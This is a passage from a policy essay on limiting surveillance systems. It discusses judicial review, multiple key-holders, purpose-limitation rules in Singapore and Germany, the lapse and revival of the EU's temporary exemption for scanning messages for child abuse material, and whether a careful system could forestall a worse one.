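A judge normally approves a search of a named suspect, but a system for finding hidden violators has no suspect until it finds a match. The European Parliament would require approval before any search, which would prevent mass scanning but miss people nobody suspects. A judge could instead review the case after a match. For example, a DNA company might report that an order had matched the list, but reveal the customer's name only once a judge agreed. This would protect innocent customers from exposure, but the system would still check every customer.

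Requiring several key-holders to consent makes secret misuse harder if they are independent. Suppose a hostile official has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each one. If three out of five must consent, the official's chance of success is just under 1 per cent. But if all five answer to the same government, a single order might be enough.

A separate agency with no police powers has less reason to look for unrelated crimes, and the IAEA is the obvious model. Police can still ask such an agency for its files, so it needs either a law that lets it refuse or a monitoring system that leaves it with no files the police could use.

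Rules that limit monitoring data to one purpose have a mixed record. In 2020, Singapore's government promised to use data from its Covid app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. In January 2021, ministers admitted that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal law and had already done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

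Germany has done better with the data from its motorway toll for lorries. The law forbids anyone, including the police, to use the data for other purposes. In 2013 detectives were looking for a lorry driver who had shot at hundreds of vehicles. They still couldn't use the toll records, even though breaking the rule would have been popular. They got around it by setting up a second monitoring system, with their own number-plate readers on several motorways, which helped them catch him.

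The German rule was probably stronger because, unlike Singapore's promise, it explicitly overrode the general powers of the police. Software can also help hold a system to its purpose, as the FBI's change to its default setting for section 702 searches showed.

### What an expiry date can achieve

Voluntary scanning of messages for child sexual abuse material in the EU is a recent test of expiry dates. Privacy law would otherwise forbid the scanning, so companies relied on a temporary exemption. Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the Derogation from ePrivacy Directive* records that the exemption ended on 3 April 2026. Governments wanted to renew it, but the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) reports that Parliament voted 311 to 228 against. Parliament had wanted an earlier end date, August 2027, and its amendments would have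 allowed searches for new images or grooming only after a specific report.

The exemption lapsed for only a few months. On 9 July, according to KOSMO's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, 314 members of the Parliament voted to reject its revival and 276 voted against rejection. The rejection failed because it needed an absolute majority of 360 at that stage. The exemption returned later that month and now runs until April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

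The law came back narrower, and no longer lets companies scan messages on a phone before encryption, which the old version had permitted, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. The expiry date therefore gave opponents a chance they would hardly have had under a permanent law to change the terms. It didn't end message scanning, even though most of the members who voted in July wanted to end it.

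Expiry dates have limited surveillance less where officials could decide on renewal. British police renewed their 28-day search zones in London continuously for years, and Japan's commission has extended the surveillance of Aum's successors every time. An expiry date is a stronger limit if a legislature has to vote on each renewal and the equipment stops working without one. Buterin's proposed AI chips would meet the second condition, because they would stop working without fresh permission every week.

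### Hard to dismantle, or a way to prevent something worse

The European case supports Sanchez's warning that an installed surveillance system is hard to dismantle. Parliament took away the companies' legal permission to scan, but by December Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo were scanning under the revived exemption. Restoring an expired law is much easier than building a surveillance system from scratch.

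If a hostile government captured a monitoring system, the danger would depend on what the system could do without its safeguards. With SecureDNA, the government could block research and perhaps learn what laboratories were ordering. With scanning software on every phone, it could search for banned photographs or opposition slogans. Bostrom's freedom tag would be more dangerous still, because it records everything its wearer does and the government could turn off the blurring of faces.

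Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. To take invented figures, suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of a crisis in which it would hastily build a surveillance system, and half of such systems become tyrannical. That gives a 10 per cent risk of tyranny. If the careful system has a 5 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical, it must cut the other risk by more than half to make the country safer, so merely having it in place when the crisis comes is not enough.

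American experience gives little reason to expect general surveillance to have so large an effect. Congress designed FISA when there was no security crisis, but the president still secretly bypassed it after September 2001. Officials who have a lawful system can decide in an emergency that it is too slow or too narrow.

The reply is more convincing for DNA screening. Baum and colleagues expect that a deliberately caused pandemic would almost certainly lead to "draconian restrictions" on biology. Screening could prevent some attacks and the restrictions that would follow them. Even if it failed, the equipment would be of little use for watching the public.
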